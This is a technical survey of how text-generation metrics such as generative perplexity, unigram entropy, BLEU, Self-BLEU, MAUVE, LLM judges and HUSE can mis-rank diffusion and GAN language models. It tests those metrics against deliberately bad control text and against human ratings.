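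Lowering the temperature is a biased way to favour probable texts, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately and makes the beginnings of sentences too predictable. Caccia and colleagues tried two less biased alternatives. Rejection sampling generates many texts and keeps those whose probability under the model exceeds a threshold, and stochastic beam search extends several candidates at once and keeps the most likely. Both gave slightly better quality-diversity curves. But rejection sampling became exponentially slower as the threshold rose, and each increase in beam size changed quality and diversity so much that the curve had only a few points. Maximum likelihood still beat RL-GAN with both methods.

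### Diffusion language models

The same problem returned with diffusion language models, for which researchers usually report generative perplexity and unigram entropy. If a generator's divergence from the scoring model stays fixed, lowering its entropy by 0.3 nats per token cuts its generative perplexity by 26%.

Pynadath and colleagues compared three models with about 150 million parameters each. MDLM starts from a fully masked text and fills it in, Duo starts from random tokens, and CANDI, their own model, combines masking with continuous noise. They chose three combinations of temperatures, and the models ranked differently on generative perplexity under each one. The table gives the temperatures, with the unigram entropy after 128 sampling steps in brackets.

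| MDLM | Duo | CANDI | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.925 (5.53) | 1.0 (5.42) | 0.875 (5.27) | CANDI |
| 1.0 (5.67) | 0.9 (5.28) | 0.925 (5.45) | Duo |
| 0.9 (5.33) | 1.0 (5.53) | 0.95 (5.57) | MDLM |

The paper describes the entropies as within about 0.3 nats of one another. That is roughly true after 128 steps, but not after eight, where the second combination gives MDLM 5.89 nats and Duo 5.07. This 0.82-nat gap in joint entropy could by itself more than double generative perplexity.

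*CANDI* (2025) compares generators by sweeping the temperature and plotting generative perplexity against unigram entropy, a curve it calls a generative frontier. To decide which part of the curve matters, the paper measures real text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that is the standard training set for models of this size. Most texts have a unigram entropy between 5.2 and 5.7 nats, with a mean of 5.432 and the middle half between 5.37 and 5.55.

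An interactive page that Pynadath and colleagues published with the paper shows how much matching changes the result. Both rows give generative perplexity after 128 steps:

| Unigram entropy | MDLM | Duo | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched (5.30, 4.83 and 5.25) | 43.8 | 27.4 | 44.8 |
| All at 5.432 | 60.6 | 57.3 | 67.0 |

Duo's perplexity is 37% lower than MDLM's in the unmatched comparison, but only 5% lower when their entropies are equal.

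When the models are matched at the entropy of real text, Duo has the lowest perplexity. But when Pynadath and colleagues matched them at a perplexity of 17.5, the value an autoregressive model gives real OpenWebText, CANDI had the highest entropy. According to *CANDI*, the two models' curves of entropy against perplexity cross at a perplexity of about 40. Neither model matches real text on both measures, so Duo is the better choice for text as varied as real text, and CANDI for text as predictable as real text, even if it is less varied.

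Some researchers compare models at a single matched entropy instead of across whole curves. *UNIFUSION* (2026) reports a perplexity of 97.8 for its small model at an entropy of 5.26, and 117.3 for DiffuGPT-S, another diffusion model, at 5.28. At a fixed divergence, the entropy difference would account for less than two percentage points of the 16.7% improvement, so lost diversity is an unlikely explanation. Several competing models had lower perplexity than *UNIFUSION*, but their entropies were between 5.01 and 5.16. Without their curves, we can't tell which model would have the lowest perplexity at 5.26.

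### Whether unigram entropy ranks models correctly

A frontier measures closeness to real text only under three assumptions, which Pynadath and colleagues state openly:

- The scorer, GPT-2 Large, is a good stand-in for the distribution of real text.
- Generative perplexity ranks models in the same order as their true cross-entropy with the scorer.
- Unigram entropy ranks models in the same order as their joint entropy, which is the entropy of whole texts.

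The assumption about entropy is the weakest. The formula for generative perplexity uses joint entropy, which, unlike unigram entropy, also depends on word order and the differences between samples.

Unigram entropy is much larger than joint entropy per token. Franca and Tong measured real OpenWebText at a generative perplexity of 17.1, whose logarithm is 2.84, and a unigram entropy of 5.48. If unigram entropy were the right quantity, the divergence of real text from the scorer would be 2.84 − 5.48 = −2.64, but a divergence can't be negative. Joint entropy must therefore be at most 2.84 nats per token, and the rule that a 0.3-nat drop in entropy lowers perplexity by 26% applies only to joint entropy. In the interactive page's figures, MDLM's unigram entropy falls by 0.13 nats between the two rows. Applying the rule to that drop would lower perplexity by 12%, but perplexity falls by 28%. Either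 the text moved closer to the scorer's distribution or joint entropy fell faster than unigram entropy, and we can't tell which from the frontier.

Lower unigram entropy does not guarantee lower joint entropy per token. Pynadath and colleagues argue that it does, because unigram entropy approximates the average entropy at each position in the text, and joint entropy per token can't exceed that average. But the average is only an upper bound, and a model with a smaller upper bound can have a higher joint entropy. For example, one model could have a bound of 5.5 and a joint entropy of 1 per token, while another has a bound of 5.3 and a joint entropy of 3.

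Unigram entropy isn't always an upper bound on joint entropy per token, either. A text of 1,024 tokens can't have a unigram entropy above ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, while uniformly random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have a joint entropy of 10.8 nats per token. Conversely, a generator that writes the same varied text every time has high unigram entropy but zero joint entropy.

The assumption can also fail for trained models. Franca and Tong tested two diffusion models, CoBit-M and Plaid, on the same benchmark:

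| Text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |

CoBit-M has both lower perplexity and higher unigram entropy than Plaid. According to Pynadath and colleagues, this is the only case in which one point per model is enough to show which model is closer to the scorer's distribution. But CoBit-M's samples overlap with one another about eleven times as much as Plaid's samples or real texts do. CoBit-M was also more than five times as far from real text as Plaid on a measure that fits a compression program to each set of texts and counts the extra bits it needs for the other set. Unigram entropy is calculated within each text, so it did not reflect the similarity between texts.

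Measuring joint entropy directly isn't feasible. In a set of 1,024 long samples, practically every text is different, so a simple estimate gives ln 1,024 for the whole text, whether the generator can write two thousand texts or billions. Position-wise entropy is more practical. It measures how varied the tokens are across samples at each position and averages the results. It is an upper bound on joint entropy per token, and it is zero for a generator that always writes the same text. But it misses dependencies within a text, so it would not fall if the second half of every sample copied the first. It also needs equal numbers of samples from each model.

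Pynadath and colleagues say that frontiers would work with any better estimate of joint entropy. Until there is one, a developer can draw a second set of curves with Self-BLEU on the diversity axis. If the two sets rank the models differently, the ranking by unigram entropy is unreliable.

Changes to the sampler can also move the whole frontier. In *Simplex Diffusion Models*, Deschenaux, Galashov and colleagues (2026) made four adjustments to their diffusion sampler. A frequency penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, was by far the most effective. With these adjustments, their model reached a generative perplexity of 17.0 at a unigram entropy of 5.46, compared with a perplexity of 15.2 for real text. Similar adjustments moved an ordinary autoregressive model's frontier to the point for real text.

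A frequency penalty directly changes how evenly a text spreads its tokens, which is what unigram entropy measures, so it can improve the frontier without improving the writing. Deschenaux and colleagues present the result as a limitation of generative frontiers and compare their models mainly on generating code, where they can run the output to check whether it is correct. Stories and reviews have no such test, so anyone comparing generators of open-ended text should apply the same sampling adjustments to all of them. The reference score must also come from the same code and the same text lengths as the generators' scores, because real OpenWebText scored 15.2 here and 17.1 in Franca and Tong's measurements.

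## Testing the score on text known to be bad

A generator can get a better score on a metric without writing any better. To find out how easily this happens, a developer can deliberately create bad text, score it, and distrust any metric that scores it close to real text.

A small test can use the toy validation text, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug". "The rug sat on the cat" is nonsense, but four of its five bigrams occur in the validation text, so its bigram precision is 0.8. Toy generator B's sensible sentence, "a cat slept on the rug", has a bigram precision of only 0.4.

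He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, turned this idea into a general method. They take human-written text, damage a copy of it in a known way, and score both against the same references. A metric fails if the damaged copy does not score worse than the original. They can also vary the amount of damage, and cutting 20% off a text should worsen the score more than cutting 10%.

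Testing a metric only on ordinary models can hide a serious weakness. Franca and Tong found a rank correlation of 0.90 between generative perplexity and a strong LLM judge across 12 trained generators. The correlation fell to 0.46 when they added four deliberately bad generators.

### A 5-gram model that scores like real text

A 5-gram model picks each word according to how often it followed the previous four words in the training text. It has no information about anything further back, so it can't keep a long sentence on one subject. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, trained one on EMNLP2017 News, a set of 300,000 sentences with a vocabulary of 5,700 words. Many four-word contexts are rare, so they used Kneser-Ney smoothing, which blends in the statistics of shorter contexts. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100:

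| Text | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 20.67 | 19.73 |
| Training data | 20.73 | 20.73 |

One of the model's sentences begins "It's going to finish me off, when a recent poll" and ends "to thank the British way of the seven years". The researchers did not collect human ratings of this text, but judging by the samples they printed, it is almost certainly poor.

The 5-gram model's BLEU-5 is within 0.06 points of that of real news, and its lower Self-BLEU suggests that its text is more varied. On the earlier composite of these two scores, the model gets 0.407 and real news gets 0.405.

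BLEU-5 only checks runs of up to five words, and the model generates its text from the statistics of five-word runs. The MaskGAN heuristic has the same weakness because it only counts matching n-grams for a few small values of n.

Even cruder text can beat real writing on BLEU. Suppose a program builds a 20-word string from five common four-word phrases, in any order. All 20 words match the reference text, along with at least 15 of the 19 bigrams, 10 of the 18 3-grams and 5 of the 17 4-grams. If clipping removes no matches, the string's BLEU-4 is at least 0.60. In Caccia and colleagues' news results, real sentences scored 0.38 and the maximum-likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8 scored 0.51. The string's BLEU-5 would be close to zero, because every 5-gram would span two phrases and few would match the reference text. But four phrases of five words each would give a BLEU-5 of at least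 0.58, compared with 0.23 for real news.

Matching real text on BLEU is therefore not a sign of good writing. When Caccia and colleagues matched the BLEU of real news, at a temperature of about 0.95, they got incoherent sentences, including one with the words "the amount of money we have of the decades and Senate". Good samples needed twice the BLEU-5 of real text. One plausible reason is that low temperatures keep the model to common wording, which reads more smoothly and matches more n-grams. Caccia and colleagues judged the samples by reading them themselves, not from ratings.

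### Sentences degraded in controlled steps

Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, damaged real sentences by varying amounts and watched how the metrics responded. The sentences came from MultiNLI, a dataset that labels each sentence with a topic. They damaged the text in three ways:

- **Fewer topics.** They drew sentences from only some of the topics and kept all topics in the reference text, which imitates mode collapse. Results varied when few topics remained, so they averaged five runs.
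- **Deleted words.** They removed each word with a fixed probability.
- **Swapped words.** They took a fraction of the words in each sentence and exchanged their positions at random.

The tests used BLEU-4, Self-BLEU and the Fréchet distance, which compares the embeddings of generated and real sentences. Self-BLEU scored one set of samples against a second set.

Neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU detected the loss of topics, while the Fréchet distance rose drastically. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that n-gram scores do not capture changes in meaning. This is unsurprising for BLEU, since every remaining sentence was genuine and BLEU grades sentences one at a time. The failure of Self-BLEU matters more, because researchers use it to detect mode collapse. Two sentences on the same topic apparently share little more wording than two sentences on different topics. A generator could therefore stop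 writing about most topics and keep a good Self-BLEU if it varied its words.

BLEU also responded weakly to deleted words but more strongly to swapped ones, partly because a swap creates more new 4-grams. Deleting one word from the middle of a sentence creates three, the ones that span the gap, while swapping two words that are far apart creates eight.

The Fréchet distance had the opposite weakness. It reacted less than BLEU to swapped words, but worsened significantly when many words were missing. Semeniuta and colleagues suspected that the cause was their embedding model, which keeps only the highest value of each feature across the sentence and so may lose information about word order. The Reverse LM score responded to all three kinds of damage, but it requires training a new language model for every set of samples, which took too much computation for tuning.

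None of these metrics would detect copying. A model that memorised its training set and replayed random sentences from it would score perfectly on all of them.

Another kind of test uses generators whose order of quality is already clear. Semeniuta and colleagues trained three language models with 32, 256 and 1,024 hidden units, and the Fréchet distance generally ranked the larger models higher. He and colleagues tested generative perplexity by fine-tuning the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and scoring their output, and the ranking depended on the scorer. With the original small GPT-2 as scorer, the fine-tuned small model had the best (lowest) perplexity, 21.1, and the other two had about 24.4. With OPT-2.7B, a larger model from another family, perplexity fell with model size as expected, from 24.2 to 19.1 to 17.2. A scorer can thus be biased towards text from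 models fine-tuned from it.

### Equal BLEU scores and unequal ratings

Semeniuta and colleagues then compared a language model with eight GANs on 600,000 short sentences from SNLI, a companion dataset to MultiNLI. They gave each model 100 trials of random settings, picked the settings with the best Fréchet distance, and retrained the model seven times from different random starting points, reporting the mean and standard deviation. The retraining was necessary because the best result of a search was usually due partly to a lucky start, and the GANs' results varied much more than the language model's.

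Human raters scored 200 sentences per model from 1 to 5 for being grammatical and understandable, with three raters per sentence. Real sentences averaged 4.27. The table shows five of the nine models:

| Model | BLEU-4 | Self-BLEU-4 | Unique 4-grams | Fréchet distance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.204 | 0.210 | 43,500 | 0.273 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN-reinforce | 0.225 | 0.226 | 34,900 | 0.316 | 3.49 |
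| SeqGAN-rollouts | 0.213 | 0.217 | 38,200 | 0.348 | 2.78 |
| LeakGAN-leak | 0.219 | 0.245 | 45,000 | 0.400 | 2.47 |
| Conv-LSTM GAN | 0.197 | 0.340 | 35,000 | 1.464 | 1.40 |

The Conv-LSTM GAN's BLEU was only 0.007 below the language model's, which had a standard deviation of 0.005 across seven runs. But the GAN produced strings such as "a young woman is sitting on a into into", and raters scored its text almost two points lower than the language model's. The GAN's high Self-BLEU would have been some warning to a developer.

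LeakGAN-leak is a harder case because it beats the language model on BLEU and on the number of unique 4-grams, and its Self-BLEU is only slightly worse. A developer who relied on these three scores might well choose it, although its human rating is 0.9 points lower than the language model's.

Across all nine models, the rank correlation with human ratings, calculated from the published averages, is 0.28 for BLEU, 0.73 for Self-BLEU and 0.80 for the Fréchet distance. Without the two GANs that raters liked least, the correlations fall to −0.11, 0.45 and 0.61. Correlations over so few models are rough, but these don't support the idea that BLEU can separate reasonably good generators. None of the models had been tuned to raise BLEU, and tuning for it would give a model more opportunity to raise the score without improving the text.

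### Four generators that need no training

Franca and Tong built four generators that write nonsense without a neural network. On OpenWebText, where each text is 1,024 tokens long, they work as follows:

- **Top-k IID** draws every token independently from the 64 most common ones.
- **Phrase bank** strings together random phrases from a bank of 5,000.
- **Mirror** draws 512 random tokens from a vocabulary of 5,000, then copies them to make the second half of the text.
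- **Periodic** writes out a list of 400 common tokens, beginning with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of", and repeats the list until the text is full. Every sample is the same.

The table compares them with real text and two trained diffusion models. MAUVE measures how closely the distribution of generated texts matches that of real texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the closest match.

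| Text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |
| Periodic | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-k IID | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

All four have a lower generative perplexity than MDLM, and Periodic's is also lower than Plaid's. Periodic has the highest unigram entropy of any text in the benchmark, about ln 400 or 5.99 nats, because its 400 tokens occur about equally often.

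Periodic's low perplexity comes from repetition. GPT-2 Large can't predict the first pass through the list, but it can copy the list once it starts again. The average surprise is ln 19.6, or about 3 nats per token, for a total of roughly 3,050 nats. If the repeats add no surprise, the first 400 tokens average 7.6 nats each, which is a perplexity of about 2,000. Some other versions of the list scored between 4.73 and 7.14, far better than real text, and their unigram entropies were in the same range as the trained models'.

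He et al. found the same weakness with random strings of common 4-grams from Wikipedia. Under GPT-2 Large, real paragraphs had a perplexity of 25.6, while strings made from the 100 most common 4-grams scored 18.2 and those made from the ten most common scored 4.5. A simple measure of 4-gram repetition within each text distinguished both sets of strings from real text. It was 0.019 for real text, 0.120 for the first set and 0.539 for the second.

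#### Why total collapse gives the lowest perplexity

A generator that always writes the scorer's most probable text gets the lowest possible generative perplexity, and Franca and Tong show that perplexity falls steadily on the way there. They start with a generator identical to the scorer R and move a share α of its probability to the most probable text x*. The average surprise of a whole text is then

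(1 − α) H(R) − α ln R(x*)

which is a straight line in α. In the earlier example with three one-token texts, perplexity is 2.38 when α is one half, between 2.83 for a generator that matches the scorer and 2 for total collapse.

The same argument applies to any metric that scores each sample separately, including BLEU against a fixed reference text. It does not apply to Self-BLEU, on which Periodic gets 1.000, the worst possible score.

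#### The text that Self-BLEU misses

Mirror's Self-BLEU is 0.053, almost the same as real text's 0.050. Each sample starts from a new random draw, so two samples share few phrases. Franca and Tong's version of Self-BLEU compares samples only in pairs, so it does not measure the copying within each one. Mirror's MAUVE score is very low, at 0.006. Its Forward BLEU, which compares the samples with real text, would probably be low too, because random tokens seldom form real phrases, but Franca and Tong do not report it.

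They also tested a repair for generative perplexity, which divides it by the exponential of position-wise entropy, the average variety of tokens at each position across samples. If L is the length of the text, the result is

exp( (KL(G‖R) − TC) / L )

where TC, the total correlation, measures how strongly the tokens in a text depend on one another. The repair removes Periodic's advantage, because its position-wise entropy is zero and its score stays the same while the scores of varied generators fall. But copying half of the text raises TC and leaves position-wise entropy unchanged, so Mirror gets a better repaired score than any trained diffusion model in the benchmark.

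MAUVE can also miss damaged text. In its usual form, it represents each text by GPT-2's internal state at the last token. Tianxing He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens in each of 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with random ones. Damage at the start lowered MAUVE only from 0.961 to 0.949, but damage at the end lowered it to 0.005. With features from RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, MAUVE fell below 0.11 wherever the damage was.

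On LM1B, a corpus of news sentences, Franca and Tong's MAUVE gave 0.004 to all four nonsense generators and only 0.009 to LangFlow, a diffusion model that writes recognisable sentences. LangFlow's printed samples lack the sentence markers that appear in the real text, which might explain part of its low score. Either way, a near-zero MAUVE score does not prove that text is nonsense.

### Collapse in a trained model

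Trained models can fail in ways similar to the word list. *CoBit* (Batzolis, Girolami and Ambrogioni, 2026) introduced a diffusion model that turns each token into a string of bits, adds noise to the bits and learns to remove it. The paper reported a generative perplexity of 19.48 and a unigram entropy of 5.40 for the larger version, CoBit-M, and neither figure suggested a problem when compared with 15.06 and 5.44 for real text.

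Franca and Tong measured a Self-BLEU of 0.545 for CoBit-M, which did signal a problem, and a randomly chosen sample that they print suggests a possible cause. A short excerpt of it repeats the same block of three headlines about US politics, ending in the word "MORE". Part of one headline, "open flights to US on", also appears in a sample from the phrase bank. This suggests that the block is boilerplate from web pages in OpenWebText, which CoBit-M may insert into many of its texts. Each text would still contain enough different words to have a normal unigram entropy.

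Giving CoBit-M more sampling steps made its standard scores look better. Batzolis and colleagues reported a perplexity of 13.06 with 384 steps and 9.87 with 512, both lower than that of real text. According to Franca and Tong, Self-BLEU rose sharply with more steps, and the samples moved further from real text on energy distance, a distributional metric. ELF-B, another diffusion model, also moved away from real text with more steps, but its fault was repetition within each sample, which lowered its unigram entropy. Self-BLEU and unigram entropy therefore detected different faults.

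Self-BLEU was also informative for other trained models. Among them, CoBit-M, FMLM and FLM had the three lowest MAUVE scores on OpenWebText and three of the four highest Self-BLEU scores.

### Human raters and LLM judges

To see whether readers agreed with the metrics, Franca and Tong had nine people compare text from the 12 trained OpenWebText generators and real text. Each rater saw the first 35 words of two anonymous texts and chose the more fluent, natural and coherent one, or skipped the pair. Franca and Tong left out the four nonsense generators because their faults are obvious. After removing four flagged answers, they had 300 comparisons, between 41 and 49 for each source, and converted them to Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

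ELF-M (1628) and Plaid (1594) rated higher than real text (1555), but this is weak evidence that they write better than people. Under the Elo formula, raters would prefer ELF-M to real text 60% of the time and Plaid 56% of the time. With about 46 comparisons per source, chance alone would typically move a win rate by about seven percentage points. A single win between two equally rated sources also moves their ratings 32 points apart, and Plaid leads real text by only 39. Franca and Tong treat the ratings as broad tiers.

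Four LLM judges then compared whole texts, in both orders, over 16,560 matches. Nemotron-3-Ultra declared the fewest ties (22% of matches), and its ranking correlated at 0.67 with the human ranking. It also rated ELF-M and Plaid above the other generators, but it rated real text far higher, at 2553 to Plaid's 2026. The difference may come from reading whole texts, since 35 words are too few for a story to become incoherent.

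As judges, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano declared ties in 58% of their matches, but like Nemotron they ranked all four nonsense generators below every trained model. MiniMax-M3 declared ties in 93%, usually because it rated both texts bad, and it ranked one of the nonsense generators, Top-k IID, above most of the trained models. Developers should therefore test an LLM judge on known-bad text too.

Even Nemotron, the best judge, missed CoBit-M's collapse, ranking it third among the generators, although human raters put it tenth of the 13 sources. Like MaskGAN's human raters, Nemotron was shown only two texts at a time, and its ratings tended to rise as diversity fell.

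### The metrics that Franca and Tong recommend

Franca and Tong first recommended measuring the divergence between generated and real text directly. The October 2026 version of their paper combines this with judgements of individual texts:

1. **Quality and diversity.** Report the Elo rating from a capable LLM judge, together with unigram entropy, to catch repetition within texts, and position-wise entropy, to catch repetition across them.
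2. **Distance from real text.** Report several metrics that represent text in different ways. They suggest MAUVE, energy distance, a comparison of the gradients that real and generated texts produce in GPT-2, and their own compression-based measure.

The choice of embedding model affects the ranking. With the model fixed, four ways of calculating distance ranked the generators almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.97, but changing the model moved ELF-M from second place to ninth. The number of samples also matters, since every generator got a higher MAUVE score with 128 samples than with 1,024.

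Self-BLEU is not on the list, and neither of the two entropy measures is a complete substitute. Both miss Mirror, for example, which the judge and the distributional metrics detect. Franca and Tong also advise anyone proposing a new metric to check that it ranks the simple generators last.

### Which faults n-gram scores catch

A developer can run the same check on an n-gram score before using it to choose models. The table lists eight kinds of control text and the likely result for each score. None of these studies measured strung-together phrases or random tokens under BLEU, so those entries come from the formula.

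| Control text | BLEU against real text | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One real sentence repeated in every sample | Misses | Catches |
| Random tokens from a large vocabulary | Catches | Misses |
| Common phrases in random order | Misses | Catches if there are few phrases |
| Output of a 5-gram model | Misses | Misses |
| Real sentences with words swapped | Catches | Not reported |
| Real sentences with words deleted | Barely changes | Not reported |
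| Real sentences on only a few topics | Misses | Misses |
| Sentences copied from the training data | Misses | Misses |

The two scores complement each other on repetition and random tokens, so a developer should always use them together. Even together, they fail to detect nonsensical sentences made of ordinary short phrases, and generators that cover only a few subjects. Longer n-grams would detect the 5-gram model's bad text, but a model with a longer context could still score well. Copying is easier to detect with n-gram novelty.

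The controls need the same number of samples, text lengths and tokenisation as the generators. If a control scores close to real text, the gap should be compared with how much the score varies between retrained copies of one model. In Semeniuta and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of BLEU-4 was usually between 0.002 and 0.01, so a control that scores only 0.01 below real text has not clearly failed.

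## Checking the score against human readers

A score that ranks nonsense last may still rank ordinary generators differently than readers would. To check, a developer has to collect human ratings of the generators' text and compare them with the score. Fedus and colleagues did not do this for the MaskGAN heuristic, since their raters only compared finished models.

### Ranking generators and ranking single texts

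A developer who is choosing a model needs the score to put generators in the same order as readers do. A program that picks the best of several outputs needs the score to order single texts as readers do, which is harder. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs* (2026), in which models fill gaps in stories, gives a formula for each kind of agreement. Suppose several generators each write a text for each of n prompts. Let Xᵢ be the readers' scores for the texts that answer prompt i, Yᵢ the metric's scores for the same texts, and C a correlation:

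text-level agreement = (1/n) × Σᵢ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

system-level agreement = C(X̄, Ȳ)

X̄ and Ȳ contain each generator's average over all the prompts.

BLEU usually agrees with human readers more closely on whole systems than on single texts, because averaging reduces noise. Suppose readers think one generator is slightly better than another, and their texts average 0.30 and 0.28 BLEU, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores follow a bell curve, a text from the better generator outscores a text from the other only 56% of the time. With 1,000 texts from each, the gap between the averages is about 4.5 times its standard error, so the better generator almost always has the higher average.

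The MaskGAN heuristic counts matches over a whole set of samples and does not score single texts, so we can only check whether it ranks generators as readers do. Corpus-BLEU averages the scores of single texts, so we can check whether it ranks both texts and generators as readers do.

### Agreement among weak systems may not carry over to strong ones

Many studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the items and ignores the size of the gaps between them. For k items without ties,

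ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( k(k² − 1) )

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a value near 0 means no relation. Here are eight imaginary generators, from best to worst according to readers:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Score's rank | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
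| d | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/504, or 0.76, which many researchers would call good agreement. But among the four best generators, ρ is −1, so a developer who used the score to choose between any two of them would always pick the worse one.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found a related problem in machine translation. They studied the systems in a 2019 translation contest, using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A single very bad system can dominate it. They therefore recalculated the correlations without the systems whose human ratings were far from the median:

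| Metric | Languages | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| BLEU | English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BLEU | Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| YiSi-2 | English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 uses word embeddings to compare a translation with the original sentence. Almost all of its agreement with human raters on German came from two unusual systems. For Gujarati, BLEU's correlation with human ratings rose when a poor system that it had scored too highly was removed. It is therefore best to report the correlation both with and without unusual systems.

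It is less certain that metrics get worse as systems improve. The contest's organisers had found that for 7 of 18 language pairs the correlation fell towards zero or below it when they kept only the four best systems. Mathur and colleagues showed that this could be due to the small samples. From German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems that ranked second to fifth, but −1 for those that ranked first to fourth.

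They also compared systems in pairs. A developer who accepts anything less than unrealistically large gains in the metric would approve many changes that make no difference to human raters. They concluded that metrics can't replace human evaluation in translation research.

*References Matter* (2025) found a similar pattern in summarisation. It compared automatic metrics with human ratings on two datasets, one of summaries that predate large language models and one of summaries by four such models. The correlations for single texts were weak or absent on both, and generally lower on the newer summaries.

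In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reused 3,240 human comparisons of text from eight combinations of GPT-2 model and decoding settings. The metrics' rank correlations with readers' judgements of how human the text seemed ranged from −0.21 to 0.98. MAUVE had the lowest correlation, −0.21, when it used GPT-2's features, but reached 0.90 with another model's. Generative perplexity reached 0.88, despite its weakness on collapsed text.

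These correlations are imprecise because each ranks only eight settings. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers ρ to 0.98, and swapping a second pair lowers it to 0.95. Liu and colleagues' own metric did best, and it was about one swap ahead of the runner-up. All eight settings use a 2019 model that is weak by current standards, and none of the compared metrics counts n-grams.

### What readers miss when they see one text at a time

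Human ratings can also miss repetition and copying. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose real writing consists of a set of equally likely sentences. One model reproduces the whole set, and another always writes the same sentence from it. A reader who sees one sentence at a time cannot tell the two models apart or distinguish either from a person. A model that copies its training data would also pass, unless the reader recognised the source.

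An LLM judge that rates texts separately has the same blind spot, as Franca and Tong point out.

Readers can judge diversity if they see several texts together. In an experiment by Tevet and Berant, crowdworkers rated the diversity of sets of replies. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.85 with whether the set's writer had been aiming for varied content, compared with 0.33 to 0.57 for distinct-n. When the researchers changed only a model's temperature, distinct-n tracked the change better than the workers' ratings did, so the score and the ratings seem to measure different things.

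In pilot experiments, people struggled with sets of more than ten texts and gave lower diversity ratings to badly written sets. Tevet and Berant therefore had workers rate the quality of one reply first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Rating a whole set at once worked better than rating the similarity of every pair, and cost about a third as much.

### HUSE: human ratings combined with model probabilities

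Hashimoto and colleagues addressed this by combining the ratings with the probability that the model gives to each text, which readers can't see. Their measure, HUSE, is based on a guessing game. A player receives a text that is equally likely to come from a person or from the model, and must say which. If the two write in the same way, even the best possible player is wrong half the time. The ideal score is twice that player's error rate, so it is 1 for a model that matches human writing exactly and 0 for a model whose texts never overlap with it.

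The best way to guess whether a person or the model wrote a text is to compare its probability in human writing with its probability under the model and pick the source with the higher one. The model's probability can be computed, but the probability in human writing is unknown, so Hashimoto and colleagues replace it with human ratings of how typical the text is. They tested this on Reddit comments, where they could count how often each sentence occurs, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the average rating and the logarithm of the frequency.

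They calculated HUSE as follows:

1. Take 100 real texts and 100 from the model.
2. Calculate each text's log-probability under the model and divide it by the text's length.
3. Have 20 crowdworkers rate each text from 1 to 5 for how typical it is, and average the ratings.
4. Plot each text as a point, with log-probability on one axis and the rating on the other, after scaling both to the same variance.
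5. Guess the source of each text from its 16 nearest neighbours on the plot. HUSE is twice the share of wrong guesses.

Doing the last step with the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, which measures quality. Any extra accuracy from the model's probabilities must then come from a lack of diversity, so the diversity score is

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

Suppose people write four sentences equally often, a model always writes the same one of them, and all four get the same ratings. The ratings don't help the player tell the model's texts from human ones, so HUSE-Q is 1. A player who also has the model's probabilities will attribute that one sentence to the model and the other three to people, and will be wrong only on the quarter of human texts that are that sentence. Half of all the texts are human, so the error rate is 1/8, and HUSE and HUSE-D are both 0.25.

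Hashimoto and colleagues applied the measure to four tasks:

| Task | Generator | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | Temperature 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Chat replies | Temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies | Temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings | Temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings | Retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
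| Headlines | Temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines | Temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |

The paper reports 1.02 for the diversity of the news sentences, but its formula gives 0.98. Lowering the temperature improved human ratings of chat replies and headlines, but it lowered HUSE in both cases because diversity fell by more than quality rose. The retrieval system, which picks the most relevant ending from the training data, gets better ratings than the neural model but has a HUSE of zero.

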